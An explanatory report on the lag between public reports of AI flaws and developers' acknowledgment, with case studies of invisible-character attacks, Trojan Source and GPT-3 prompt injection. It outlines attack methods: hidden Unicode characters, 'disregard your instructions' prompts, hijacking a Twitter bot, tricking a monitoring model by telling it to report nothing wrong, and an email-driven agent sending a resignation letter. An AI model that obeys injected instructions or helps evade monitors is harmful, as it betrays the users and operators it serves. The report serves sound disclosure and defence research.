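# How Long AI Developers Take to Acknowledge Publicly Known Vulnerabilities

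## Discovery, acknowledgment and repair

The acknowledgment lag of an AI flaw is the time between the first public report of it and the developer's public confirmation that it exists. Here, the developer is the company that builds or operates the system. Outsiders find many of the flaws in chatbots and other AI products. Some report them privately to the developer and wait, while others immediately post them on a forum. The developer may take hours, months or years to confirm a publicly reported flaw, and sometimes never does.

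Delays in acknowledgment matter because most people use chatbots through the developer's servers and cannot fix vulnerabilities themselves. They can only change how they use the chatbot, for example by disconnecting it from their mailbox, and they need to know something is wrong before they can do that. According to GCVE's *Practical Guide to Vulnerability Handling and Disclosure* (2026), a manual from an initiative that catalogs software vulnerabilities, disclosure may have to come before a fix exists if attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability or users need to protect themselves.

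Attackers also read public reports. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş studied 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them, and found that the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000 after disclosure (cited in Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026, *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*). The vulnerabilities were in conventional software, so the figure may not apply to chatbots.

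### Four kinds of flaw

A vulnerability is a weakness in an AI system that someone could use to cause harm, and an exploit is one way of using it. "Flaw" is a broader term, because a chatbot can also misbehave without an attacker.

A **jailbreak** is an input that gets a model to break its developer's content rules, such as a rule against helping to build weapons. Some models resist jailbreaks much better than others. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models and broke two of them for under $300 each. FAR.AI found no reusable jailbreak for the other two and estimated that one would likely cost more than $14,000. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes safeguards as improving, but AISI had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

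**Prompt injection** is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user or operator. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job candidate who hides an instruction to approve the application in a CV, which a recruiter's screening tool then reads. The recruiter has done nothing unusual and may never notice the instruction.

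**Training-data extraction** means getting a model to output passages it memorized in training, which can include personal details or copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered almost all of the first Harry Potter novel, nearly word for word, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

**Persona breakdown** is a chatbot's departure from its intended character, for example into hostility. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) calls the gradual form persona drift and reports that it often begins without any attack, when a user is emotionally vulnerable or presses the model to reflect on how it works. In one test conversation, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts in a simulated user in distress.

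### Seven dates

Security researchers have long divided the life of a software vulnerability into dated events. CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University, helps researchers and companies coordinate disclosures. Its *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* describes a model with one event for when the vendor learns of a vulnerability and another for when the public does. The model treats the public learning from the vendor's own announcement as the same event as the public learning from a researcher's conference talk. Measuring an acknowledgment lag requires dating the announcement and the talk separately, which leads to a list of seven dates.

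| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| First found | Someone first observes the flaw |
| Developer notified | Someone reports the flaw to the developer |
| Receipt | The developer confirms that the report has arrived |
| First public report | Someone other than the developer describes the flaw where anyone can read it |
| Public acknowledgment | The developer states publicly that the flaw exists |
| Mitigation | The developer makes a change that blocks known exploits or reduces harm but leaves the underlying weakness |
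| Fix | The developer makes a change that removes the underlying weakness |

The order of events varies by case and depends largely on the finder. Full disclosure means publishing the details widely at once. Its supporters say this makes vendors patch faster, according to ISACA's *The Window of Exposure*. Coordinated disclosure means telling the developer privately first and publishing after an agreed or fixed period, often the 90 days customary in software security. A finder who wants to tell the developer first may have nowhere to send the report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found no disclosure channel at 36% of the 264 AI vendors they examined in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*.

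Each interval is one date minus another:

- time to receipt = receipt − developer notified
- disclosure window = first public report − developer notified
- acknowledgment lag = public acknowledgment − first public report
- time to mitigation = mitigation − first public report
- time to fix = fix − first public report

A framework that Kymberlee Price and Jake Kouns presented in 2015, and that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy adapt, includes a "vendor response time", which measures how long the vendor takes to acknowledge a researcher's private report. The acknowledgment lag starts at publication instead, so it measures how long everyone else waited for an acknowledgment.

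In an invented case, a researcher finds on day 0 that a store's shopping assistant can reveal other customers' orders. The researcher writes to the developer on day 4, gets a confirmation of receipt on day 6, and publishes on day 94. The developer switches on a filter that stops the published exploit on day 101, admits the flaw in a blog post on day 108, and releases a redesigned assistant that can no longer reach other people's orders on day 260. The developer took 6 − 4 = 2 days to confirm receipt, the disclosure window was 94 − 4 = 90 days, and the acknowledgment lag was 108 − 94 = 14 days. Users had the filter 7 days after publication, a week before the developer said why it was needed, and they had the fix 166 days after publication.

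The lag is negative when the developer discloses the vulnerability first. If the store's developer had published a warning on day 80 and the researcher's article had still appeared on day 94, the lag would have been 80 − 94 = −14 days.

Suppose a user posts a screenshot of a different flaw on day 30 and the developer never mentions it. With no acknowledgment date, someone who checks on day 400 can say only that the lag is at least 370 days. Recording the lag as zero would be false, and leaving the case out would make developers look quicker than they are.

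Open cases like this one also limit which summary statistics can be calculated. If the three lags above belonged to three separate flaws (−14, 14 and at least 370 days), the median would be 14 days whatever the silent developer did later. The mean would be at least 123 days and would keep rising until that developer responded. The median and mean can also differ widely when the data are complete. In a 2020 study of public exploit code that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite, the median time to publication of an exploit was 2 days and the mean was 91.

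*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), a study of programs that connect AI models to outside tools, reports a time of 37.3 days from disclosure to fix for vulnerabilities that maintainers had repaired. For unrepaired ones, it reports 92.3 days from disclosure to the end of data collection.

Some flaws may never get a repair date. David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, because a language model only predicts the next piece of text and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports that OpenAI has conceded much the same about attacks on AI browsers, including its own ChatGPT Atlas. A developer can acknowledge such a vulnerability promptly and still have no fix to offer.

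### Receipt and acknowledgment

In security guides, "acknowledging" a report means confirming its receipt rather than admitting a vulnerability. GCVE advises companies to confirm within 24 to 48 hours that a report has arrived and that someone will review it. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners, gives a period of two to three business days. The company may not have tried to reproduce the problem by then, so the acknowledgment doesn't show whether the report is right. Usually only the researcher sees it.

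In the book-extraction study, Ahmed and colleagues discovered in August 2025 that their method worked, and on September 9 they notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. They write that the first three "acknowledged our disclosure", which establishes only that those companies received it, and they give no date. When the 90-day window closed on December 9, the method still worked on some of the systems. The paper appeared in January 2026 and records no public admission by any of the four companies. Counting "acknowledged" as a public admission would credit three of them with candor that the paper does not support. It would also give them a negative lag, because they acknowledged the disclosure before the paper appeared.

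Mislabeled dates have distorted much larger datasets. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that 40% of the exploitation dates in their first run of measurements were really the dates when someone published exploit code. After they corrected the labels, the number of vulnerabilities apparently exploited before disclosure fell from 458 to 86.

Some responses from developers fall between silence and admission. GCVE tells companies to distinguish "not affected" from "not yet reproduced", since the second leaves the question open. A press office that says it is looking into reports has acknowledged the reports but not the flaw. It is harder to classify a company that agrees its chatbot behaves as described but calls the behavior expected and so denies that it is a vulnerability. Two careful people could date that company's acknowledgment differently.

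### Problems of measurement

Even for ordinary software, public records mostly lack the dates when a vulnerability was reported to the developer and when the developer acknowledged it. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation and could date the public disclosure of 98% of them, but none had a published date for either the report or the acknowledgment. Anyone who wants those dates for a chatbot vulnerability has to piece them together from blog posts, press statements and any correspondence released by the researchers who reported it.

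The first public report is easier to find, but researchers can rarely be certain it was the first. By default, CERT/CC records the date it published its own notice as the date a vulnerability became public, and it asks readers to point out any earlier reports. The earliest known post gives only the latest possible start of the lag, so the measured lag grows if someone finds an older one.

A flaw can also be public for months before many people notice it. Someone might describe it in a forum thread with a dozen visitors, and a newspaper might report it four months later. Measuring from the newspaper report would leave out months in which any attacker who found the thread could have used the flaw. The acknowledgment lag as defined above starts with the thread, so it can include months in which the developer may have known nothing. A long lag therefore does not by itself prove that the developer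 knew and kept quiet. Showing that also requires the notification date.

Short lags are hard to measure because many sources give the date but not the time. If a post and the developer's reply carry the same date, either could have come first. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy record the lag in such cases as an interval from −1 to +1 day rather than as zero.

It can be even harder to determine when a vulnerability was mitigated. Developers of installed software have to tell users about an update before users can apply it, but the operator of an online service can change it without telling anyone, as the CERT/CC model allows. CISA urges companies to avoid silent fixes, which are released without mentioning the vulnerability. If a developer releases one anyway, outsiders can only retry the exploit to see whether it still works.

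A failed retry is weak evidence that a language model is safe, because the same request can fail many times and then succeed. In one run, Ahmed and colleagues needed 258 attempts to get past Claude 3.7 Sonnet's refusals and 5,179 to get past those of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A tester who stopped at 1,000 would have recorded GPT-4.1 as safe. On November 29, during the disclosure window, the same researchers noticed that the Claude 3.7 Sonnet series was no longer available in Claude's user interface. It may have been removed earlier, and because companies routinely retire old models, the removal may have been unrelated to their report.

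The choice of cases can also bias estimates of delay, in either direction. A chatbot flaw becomes famous because it was funny or alarming, or because the company handled it badly. One that a developer admits and blocks within a day gets little coverage, so the well-known cases overrepresent long delays. But the longest delays would be missing too, because a flaw that the developer ignored and nobody followed up leaves no chronology. Public collections are also selective. The AI Incident Database, from which Piao and colleagues drew 1,130 incidents, depends on what journalists, users and researchers choose to submit.

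Conventional software has at least one steadier data series. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors, allows 120 days for a fix and publishes the dates of each report and release. *SoK* (2026), a survey of language models in vulnerability research, sampled 1,417 of the program's advisories and found that the median time from report to release stayed between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. Because the program publishes both quick and slow cases, the median does not depend on which cases drew public attention. However, it covers only cases that vendors fixed, and it measures how long repair took, not how soon vendors publicly acknowledged the vulnerabilities.

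## Invisible-character attacks, 2021

A computer stores text as a sequence of numbered characters, which can differ from what a reader sees. Some characters are invisible. Others look identical, like the Latin and Cyrillic versions of "a". Control characters, meant for mixing English with Hebrew or Arabic, can make text appear in a different order from the one in storage. Spammers had occasionally used such tricks to get past filters. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) tried them on language software from Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Every system they tested was vulnerable.

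### Bad Characters

The group, mostly from the University of Cambridge, tested five open models and three commercial services: Google Translate, Microsoft's translation service and Google's Perspective, which scores comments for toxicity. Without access to the models' internals, their program made hidden changes to a sentence, kept the ones that most disrupted the model's output and varied those again. In one example, a reader sees a request to send money to account 1234, but the French translation has account 4321. In another, hidden characters cut an insult's toxicity score from 96.8% to 8.2%. Three hidden changes were enough to break most of the models.

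The paper went online in June 2021. In April, *Fall of Giants* (2021) had already described how zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen, could mislead commercial text-analysis services. The acknowledgment lag therefore starts no later than April for zero-width characters and no later than June for lookalike letters and reordering.

When the group notified the companies is less clear. Nicholas Boucher later wrote in a doctoral thesis, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (2024), that the group notified contacts at the affected companies, but gave no exact date. A version of the paper from December 11, 2021 describes how Google's search engine behaved before the disclosure, so the notice came earlier than that. It could have come before or after the June preprint.

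More than two years after the notice, Boucher reported "virtually no changes". The exception was Google Translate, which had become robust to lookalike letters and invisible characters but was still vulnerable to reordered characters. Piao and colleagues likewise write that the group received little response. Neither account mentions a public admission by any of the five companies. If there was none before Boucher submitted the thesis in December 2023, the lag from the June paper was at least 29 months.

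Google may also have changed its search engine. Before the disclosure, a search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, but it returned none when padded with 250 zero-width joiners (a type of invisible character). In Boucher's later tests, zero-width joiners scored 2% on a measure of how much they disrupted Google's results. The zero-width space, also invisible, scored 68%, and a reordering character scored 99%. A block aimed at the published example would produce that pattern. Such a block would be a mitigation, since people could still disrupt the results with other hidden characters.

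### Trojan Source

On The CyberWire's security podcast *Research Saturday 11.20.21* (2021), Boucher said that after *Bad Characters* the researchers asked what else malicious encodings could do. They soon settled on compilers, which turn source code into software a computer can run. On June 26, 2021, they found that reordering characters could make code look harmless to a human reviewer while the compiler read something different. An attacker could use this to hide a back door in a shared component, and every product built on it would inherit the back door. Boucher and thesis adviser Ross Anderson named the attack Trojan Source.

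The researchers reported this attack much more formally than the earlier flaw. Between July 25 and August 4 they sent a two-page summary, with suggested defenses, to 13 companies and open-source organizations. Five of the 13 took reports through outside platforms (HackerOne or Bugcrowd), four through their own web forms and four by email. The number of recipients rose to 19 as the researchers learned of more affected products. *Trojan Source*, the paper on the attack, counts three recipients brought in by CERT/CC in addition to the 19, while the thesis includes CERT/CC's additions in the 19. The researchers published on November 1, 99 days after the first report.

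*Talking Trojan* (2022) treats the episode as a natural experiment, because many organizations had received a report of the same flaw within a few months. It compares firms with nonprofits, firms that handled reports themselves with firms that outsourced the job, and responses to Trojan Source with responses to Bad Characters.

All 19 recipients confirmed receipt. The outsourced platforms often replied within a few hours, but they closed many of the reports as harmless. Boucher found that they recognized familiar types of bug but handled new ones badly, partly because each client sets what the platform may accept. The researchers could usually get a report reconsidered by asking for a full-time employee of the client company to look at it. Some companies with in-house systems also stalled, and the researchers made progress with them by writing to people they already knew.

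Eleven of the 19 recipients had bug bounty programs. Five recipients paid between $525 and $5,000 each, for a total of $11,232, and two of those five had at first refused. Commercial firms were more likely to pay than nonprofit projects (r = 0.46), but with only 19 recipients, the correlation barely reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Nine recipients committed to a patch. The Rust programming language project released a compiler warning and a security advisory alongside the researchers' announcement, so its acknowledgment lag was at most about a day. GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket, where programmers store and share code, added warnings about the reordering characters to their websites, and Microsoft added them to its editor Visual Studio Code. These changes only mitigated the attack, because the characters still worked and reviewers had to notice the warnings. The developers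 of the Julia language received no advance notice but banned the dangerous uses after publication. Oracle, which maintains Java, closed the report as "Not a Bug" and argued that review tools should catch such code.

### How much machine learning explains

| | Bad Characters | Trojan Source |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Translation, moderation and other text models | Compilers, code editors and code-sharing sites |
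| Recipients | Companies behind the models tested | 19 companies and open-source organizations |
| Route | Contacts at the companies | Official reporting channels, then CERT/CC |
| Bounties | None sought | Five, totaling $11,232 |
| Result | One partial repair in over two years | Nine commitments to patch |

Boucher suggests several reasons why developers might leave machine-learning systems unrepaired. Retraining a large model takes time and money. Programmers who build operating systems expect to ship urgent patches, but data scientists may not. People also expect less reliability from language software, and journalists pay less attention when it fails. Within a company, the security and machine-learning teams can each expect the other to deal with the problem.

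The cost of retraining is a weak explanation in this case, because the researchers had proposed defenses that didn't require it, such as deleting invisible characters before the text reached the model. Invisible characters already had no effect on three of the eight systems, perhaps because their software discarded them. The researchers also tested a broader defense, which turned each sentence into a picture and read it back with text-recognition software. On Facebook's translation model, it stopped every attack that used invisible, reordering or deletion characters, and most of those that used lookalike letters. However, it lowered the translation score on ordinary text by 6.2%, a loss that a company with a popular translator might reasonably refuse to accept. Lookalike letters are the hardest to handle because Unicode, the standard list of characters, is so large, but Google dealt with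 them in Google Translate.

The flaws also differed in severity and timing. A back door in shared code can spread to many products. A wrong translation or a hateful comment that slips past a filter can do serious harm, but it does not spread this way. In May 2021, after attackers compromised the software company SolarWinds, the US government ordered its software suppliers to strengthen their defenses. The first Trojan Source reports came two months later.

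Publicity also differed. The Trojan Source website had 38,888 visitors in its first two days, and the security writers Brian Krebs and Bruce Schneier covered the attack. Schneier called it "really clever" in *Hiding Vulnerabilities in Source Code*, a post on his blog, Schneier on Security. The recipients also knew publication was coming, and the researchers noticed more interest once they had official vulnerability numbers to cite.

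Private reports can fail in other industries too. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) examined the internet-facing systems of 129 organizations, and the researchers sent reports covering 40 of them in March 2026. Eight months later, about half of the serious problems were gone, but organizations that had received a report had done no better than the rest. *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026) studied services that leak personal data through links in text messages, and the researchers got no response for 132 domains. One provider had assumed their report was a scam.

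Boucher explains that the group did not submit Bad Characters to bug bounty programs because flaws in machine-learning systems did not seem to be in scope. That was a reasonable guess. Even in Piao and colleagues' 2025 study, only 18% of AI vendors explicitly addressed AI security in their disclosure documents.

Conventional software teams also responded inconsistently. Microsoft changed Visual Studio Code, but the researchers got no commitment from the team behind its programming language C#. Google improved its translator, but the researchers got no commitment for its programming language Go.

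The numbers are also small. Nine of 19 recipients committed to patch Trojan Source, and one of five companies partly repaired Bad Characters. Five responses drawn at random from the combined 24 would include at most one positive response about 28% of the time. Machine learning probably accounts for some of the gap, mainly because nobody was clearly responsible for fixing the problem and there was no obvious place to report it. The comparison cannot separate that effect from the effects of severity, deadlines and publicity.

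### One flaw, many developers

A flaw shared by many companies has one first public report but a separate acknowledgment date for each developer. Reporting it also takes a lot of work. In a 2022 post on the Cambridge group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, the researchers say some vendors insisted on a web form, others on an outside platform or email. Answering questions from the first 13 recipients soon became a full-time job for several weeks.

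CERT/CC offers a shared message board for such cases, and it accepted Trojan Source on the day the researchers asked. But companies typically pay no bounty for reports that arrive through CERT/CC, so a researcher who wants the money has a reason to approach the paying companies first and everyone else later. Five days after the release, an academic conference rejected the Trojan Source paper, partly because the publicity had revealed who wrote it.

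Telling more organizations about a vulnerability also makes it harder to keep secret. The researchers found that two recipients had experimented with the technique in public before the agreed date. Some people have proposed a center to route reports among AI companies in response to these difficulties.

In July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, by Andy Zou and colleagues, described another flaw that affected several companies' chatbots. The researchers used an automated search on open models to find strings of text that, when added to a forbidden request, often made other companies' chatbots comply as well. They warned OpenAI, Google and Anthropic before publication. That August, Will Knight reported in Wired, in *A New Attack Impacts Major AI Chatbots*, that each company had blocked the strings in the paper but that none could block such attacks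 in general. Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, gave Knight new strings that worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard.

A Google spokesperson told Knight that the issue affected language models in general, which amounts to a public acknowledgment within a week of publication. The affected systems also used machine learning, so the type of target alone cannot explain the long silence over Bad Characters. By 2023 the companies had famous products to defend, the attack was in the news, and they could quickly block a list of known strings.

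### Current systems

In 2023 Boucher tested Microsoft's Bing chatbot and Google's Bard, both released after the *Bad Characters* disclosure. On a measure of how much the attacks disrupted the web sources the chatbots cited, characters that reorder text scored 100% for both. Lookalike letters scored 93% for Bing and 100% for Bard, and the other hidden characters scored between 18% and 40%. Two of the companies that heard about the weakness in 2021 had therefore released new products that had it.

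There is less evidence about the models of 2026. The program garak, which scans language models for vulnerabilities, includes a test based on *Bad Characters*. Its developers evidently think the weakness is worth checking for, but the test's existence does not show how many models fail it.

*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (November 2026) lists Trojan Source among the threats to AI coding agents. If an agent asks permission to run a command, hidden characters could make the command on the screen differ from the one that runs. The paper cites Boucher and Anderson's 2023 work for its claim that most compilers accept these characters, so the claim is not new evidence about today's compilers.

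Zou and colleagues published only examples of the strings their search could produce, so blocking those strings did not fix the underlying weakness. FAR.AI tested jailbreaks in general in 2026, and two of four leading models resisted them, but these tests do not establish whether the 2023 search method still works.

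## Prompt injection in GPT-3, 2022

OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020 and sold access to businesses to build into their own products. For example, a business could make a translation tool by writing an instruction in English to translate whatever followed, and its software would add each user's text underneath. In 2022, several people noticed that if the user's text also contained an instruction, GPT-3 would often follow it instead of the business's. OpenAI apparently received a private report of this in May, four months before the flaw became widely known. The company's earliest known public statement on the problem came ten months after that report.

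### From private report to public joke

Preamble, an AI security company, came across the flaw, which it called "command injection", while using GPT-3 to sort text into categories. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company wrote to OpenAI at 4:11 p.m. on May 3, 2022, and OpenAI confirmed receipt at 4:41 p.m. Preamble sent more examples the next day. Its chronology lists no later reply from OpenAI and no agreed date for publication.

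In September, Preamble's researchers and a colleague at Tufts University described the flaw in a preprint, *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Cefalu and colleagues, 2022). They wrote 40 prompts that told a model to disregard its instructions and give a particular wrong answer. In their GPT-3 example, the model rated the wrong answer as more likely than the right one by a margin of almost 14%. They also tested three smaller models, and the method worked 42.5% of the time on BERT and 67.5% of the time on RoBERTa and ALBERT. These three models fill in missing words and were not built to follow instructions, so they may sometimes have copied a word from the prompt.

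The paper called the flaw a major security vulnerability, but most of its measurements concerned text classification, so a business with a GPT-3 product could easily have overlooked it.

Riley Goodside, a data scientist at Copy.ai, reached many more people by posting examples on Twitter on the evening of September 11 in the United States (September 12 in Europe). In one, GPT-3 was supposed to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence asked for a taunt instead, and GPT-3 printed it. GPT-3 still printed the taunt after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks.

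The programmer Simon Willison named the attack the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). He also showed that an attacker could make a product reveal the instructions its developer had written, which some start-ups might consider their main trade secret.

On September 15, Twitter users tried the attack on a real product. The remote-jobs site Remoteli.io ran a bot that used GPT-3 to reply cheerfully to tweets about remote work. People added their own instructions to their tweets, and the bot soon posted replies confessing to causing the Challenger space shuttle disaster and threatening to overthrow the president, as well as its original instructions. Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022) reports that hundreds of people joined in before the bot shut down.

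Remoteli.io suffered the damage, which was mostly embarrassment. The site could rewrite the bot's instructions or switch it off, but could not fix GPT-3 itself. Willison told Ars Technica that it would be surprising if any GPT-3 bot were safe from the attack.

Preamble released its correspondence with OpenAI a week later. Preamble researcher Jonathan Rodriguez Cefalu explained in a comment on Schneier's blog that the attack was in the news and people had begun using it. Cefalu wrote late on September 23 that the release was happening "today", but Preamble dates it to September 22.

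| Date | Event | Days after the private report |
|---|---|---|
| May 3, 2022 | Preamble reports the flaw and OpenAI confirms receipt | 0 |
| May 4 | Preamble sends more examples | 1 |
| September 5 | Preamble's researchers submit their preprint | 125 |
| September 12 | Willison names the attack | 132 |
| September 15 | Twitter users hijack the Remoteli.io bot | 135 |
| September 22 | Preamble releases its correspondence | 142 |

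The preprint counts as the first public report because it came before Goodside's tweets, although the tweets drew more attention and The Register credited Goodside with the discovery, as AI Incident Database's *GPT-3-Based Twitter Bot Hijacked Using Prompt Injection Attacks* shows. The disclosure window was therefore about 125 days, compared with the customary 90, and may have been slightly longer because preprint servers often take a day or more to post a paper.

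### Evidence for the May report

Preamble benefits commercially if people believe it discovered prompt injection. It paid for the preprint, which is presented as the first paper, to its authors' knowledge, to identify a major vulnerability in the public version of GPT-3. Cefalu claims the discovery outright in his comment.

Outside accounts support Preamble's account but mostly rely on it. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, a post for the security consultancy NCC Group, also puts Cefalu's report in May and Goodside's tweets in September, but cites Preamble's own page for the May report. Selvi overlooks the preprint in writing that the flaw stayed private until Goodside's tweets. On October 13, Schneier added a line to *Prompt Injection/Extraction Attacks against AI Systems* (2022) crediting Cefalu with the discovery, almost three weeks after Cefalu commented on the post.

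The preprint is stronger evidence because Branch and colleagues submitted it on September 5, before the attack became famous, to a server that Preamble does not control. It mentions a report to the OpenAI team that ran the GPT-3 Playground, a web page for trying out the model. Preamble had much less reason to invent such a report at that time.

The preprint does not include the date Preamble sent the report. The May 3 date and the half-hour reply come from Preamble's images of its emails. The images are probably genuine, but nobody outside the two companies appears to have confirmed them. An error in the date would change the disclosure window but not the acknowledgment lag, which starts with the preprint.

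It is harder to establish who noticed the flaw first, because anyone with access to GPT-3 could have run into it and told nobody. Goodside probably found it independently, since Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* attributes the September publicity to more researchers finding it.

### Why the flaw resists repair

GPT-3 received the developer's instructions and the user's text as one stream, and nothing in it forced the model to treat the instructions as commands and the user's text as material to work on, as the developer intended. The model predicted what text was likely to come next. If the user's text canceled the original task and set a new one, the most likely continuation was often an answer to the new task.

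Whether Goodside's attack worked depended on its wording. Selvi tried six versions of it on the same translation prompt. Four worked, and GPT-3 translated the other two into French. Only the four that worked contained the word "translate". Selvi suggests that an attack has to connect somehow with the developer's instructions.

Selvi also changed GPT-3's task without giving it any command. Some developers set a task by showing the model a few examples, such as English sentences followed by their Spanish translations. Selvi's input contained examples in which each output repeated its input, and GPT-3 began repeating text instead of translating it. A filter that looked only for suspicious commands would have missed this attack.

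Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is a language for giving databases commands. If a website looks up customers by inserting whatever a visitor types into a SQL command, a visitor who types SQL instead of a name might be able to delete the whole customer list. In both attacks, a program joins trusted instructions to untrusted text, and the database or language model follows the attacker's instructions in that text.

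Parameterized queries are a reliable defense against SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database handles the text as data, whatever it contains. Willison hoped OpenAI could offer something similar, with separate fields for instructions and data.

One version of GPT-3 already had separate fields for instructions and data, but instructions in the data field could still override the intended ones. The programmer entered the two texts separately, but the model interpreted both. In April 2023, Willison added that a true equivalent of parameterized queries looked extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, given how language models were built.

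The comparison with SQL injection fails because SQL has a formal grammar and English does not. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison quotes a programmer known as Glyph, who points out that SQL injection depends on syntax errors that programmers can correct. A sentence asking a model to do something else contains no such error. The software cannot delete every command either, because a translator has to read commands to translate them.

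The Record reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also rejects the comparison and prefers to call a language model a "confused deputy". This older term describes a program that an attacker can trick into using powers the attacker lacks. The term is also an imperfect fit, because the usual remedies for confused deputies do not work on language models.

People proposed partial defenses within days. Goodside suggested quoting the user's text in a standard data format, but another programmer found an attack that appeared to get around this. Others suggested using a second AI model to look for attacks. Marco Buono got the second model to report that nothing was wrong by including an instruction to do so in his input.

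Selvi was more optimistic about combining defenses. A developer could limit the length of inputs, accept only expected characters, and check whether the output had the right form. Selvi thought enough of these defenses together could make a harmful attack nearly impossible in practice. Willison objected that stopping 99% of attacks only delays an attacker who can keep trying. Each new model could also respond to the same words differently, so developers would have to retest their defenses.

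The right answer depends partly on the product. If a tool needs only a phone number, its developer can reject everything except digits and a few symbols. An assistant that summarizes email has to accept almost any text and may also be able to send messages. The NCSC therefore advises developers to consider what an attacker could do with the model's tools.

### OpenAI's first acknowledgment

Gizmodo asked OpenAI about the attack in September 2022, through Twitter and by email, and got no immediate response. The company's earliest known public statement on the problem appeared on March 1, 2023, in a technical document about ChatML, a format for the text that ChatGPT's models receive. *ChatML and the ChatGPT API* (Rickard, 2023) describes the document as part of the launch of a service that let other companies build on ChatGPT.

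ChatML labels each message with its source, such as the developer or the user. OpenAI wrote that these labels offered a chance to "mitigate and eventually solve injections", because the model could distinguish instructions by source. OpenAI also wrote that if a developer passed everything to the model as plain text, users could type the labels themselves and make their messages look like the developer's. It compared this type of injection to SQL injection.

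This acknowledgment was only a passing remark in a document for programmers, and it did not mention Preamble's report or warn customers whose products already used GPT-3. Still, OpenAI admitted that the problem existed by saying it hoped to solve it eventually.

The acknowledgment lag was therefore at most 177 days counting from the preprint, or 170 days counting from Willison's post. If Preamble's date is right, OpenAI had known for about 302 days.

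OpenAI may have acknowledged prompt injection before March 2023, which would make the lag shorter. Its safety advice for developers tells them to test whether prompt injections can redirect their products, but it is unclear when that advice first appeared. If acknowledgment requires a plain public warning that the problem is unsolved, the date could be as late as October 2025, more than three years after the preprint.

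Preamble says the flaw remained in September 2022 because it had no quick, easy fix. That explains why OpenAI did not repair GPT-3, but the company could still have warned its customers. A warning might have persuaded Remoteli.io to have a person review its bot's tweets. But it would also have taught the attack to more people, at a time when few knew about it and nobody could reliably stop it. This argument for silence became much weaker once Goodside's examples had spread. OpenAI's earliest known statement came more than five months after that.

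### OpenAI's position since 2023

ChatML did not solve the problem. The labels identified where a message came from, but the model also had to learn which messages should take priority. OpenAI conceded in its document that it had trained its models on only a few developer messages of the new type, and that the models gave much more weight to examples in users' messages.

In May 2023, *Delimiters won’t save you from prompt injection* (Willison, 2023) criticized OpenAI training materials that recommended marking off the user's text with special characters. Willison called this the first solution OpenAI had published, apparently not counting ChatML, and said it did not work.

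OpenAI's researchers then tried to train models to put a developer's instructions ahead of text from users and strangers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new 'instruction hierarchy' could make AI models harder to fool* reports that they traced the problem to models often giving both the same priority. OpenAI used the method in GPT-4o Mini, which it released in July 2024. According to Qian at BTW Media, Olivier Godement, who led OpenAI's platform for developers, said it would prevent the prompt injections that had become internet jokes, but this claim did not cover new attacks.

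The risks were greater by 2025, when OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a browser in which an AI agent could read web pages and act on them, sometimes while logged in to the user's accounts. An attacker could hide instructions in a page or an email for the agent to read. Researchers had already used similar attacks to make other assistants leak private data.

Shortly after the launch of ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" on Twitter (Willison, 2025, *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*). When Fortune (2025) asked OpenAI for comment, the company pointed to Stuckey's statement, so it was more than his personal opinion.

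Willison welcomed the admission but doubted the defenses. One of them, Watch Mode, was supposed to pause the agent on sensitive sites whenever the user looked away. Willison tried it on GitHub and a bank's site, and the agent did not pause on either.

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (November 7, 2025) called resistance to prompt injection "a hard, open problem". It also gave a new account of the term, saying the name came from the idea that a third party, neither the user nor the AI, could mislead the model. In Willison's original examples, a product's user attacked the business that ran it. OpenAI's narrower definition fits browser agents well, but it leaves out the attack on the Remoteli.io bot.

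OpenAI went further on December 22, writing in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It had trained an AI model to invent attacks on Atlas, and the model had found a new class of them. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office message. The agent read a malicious email in the user's inbox and sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead.

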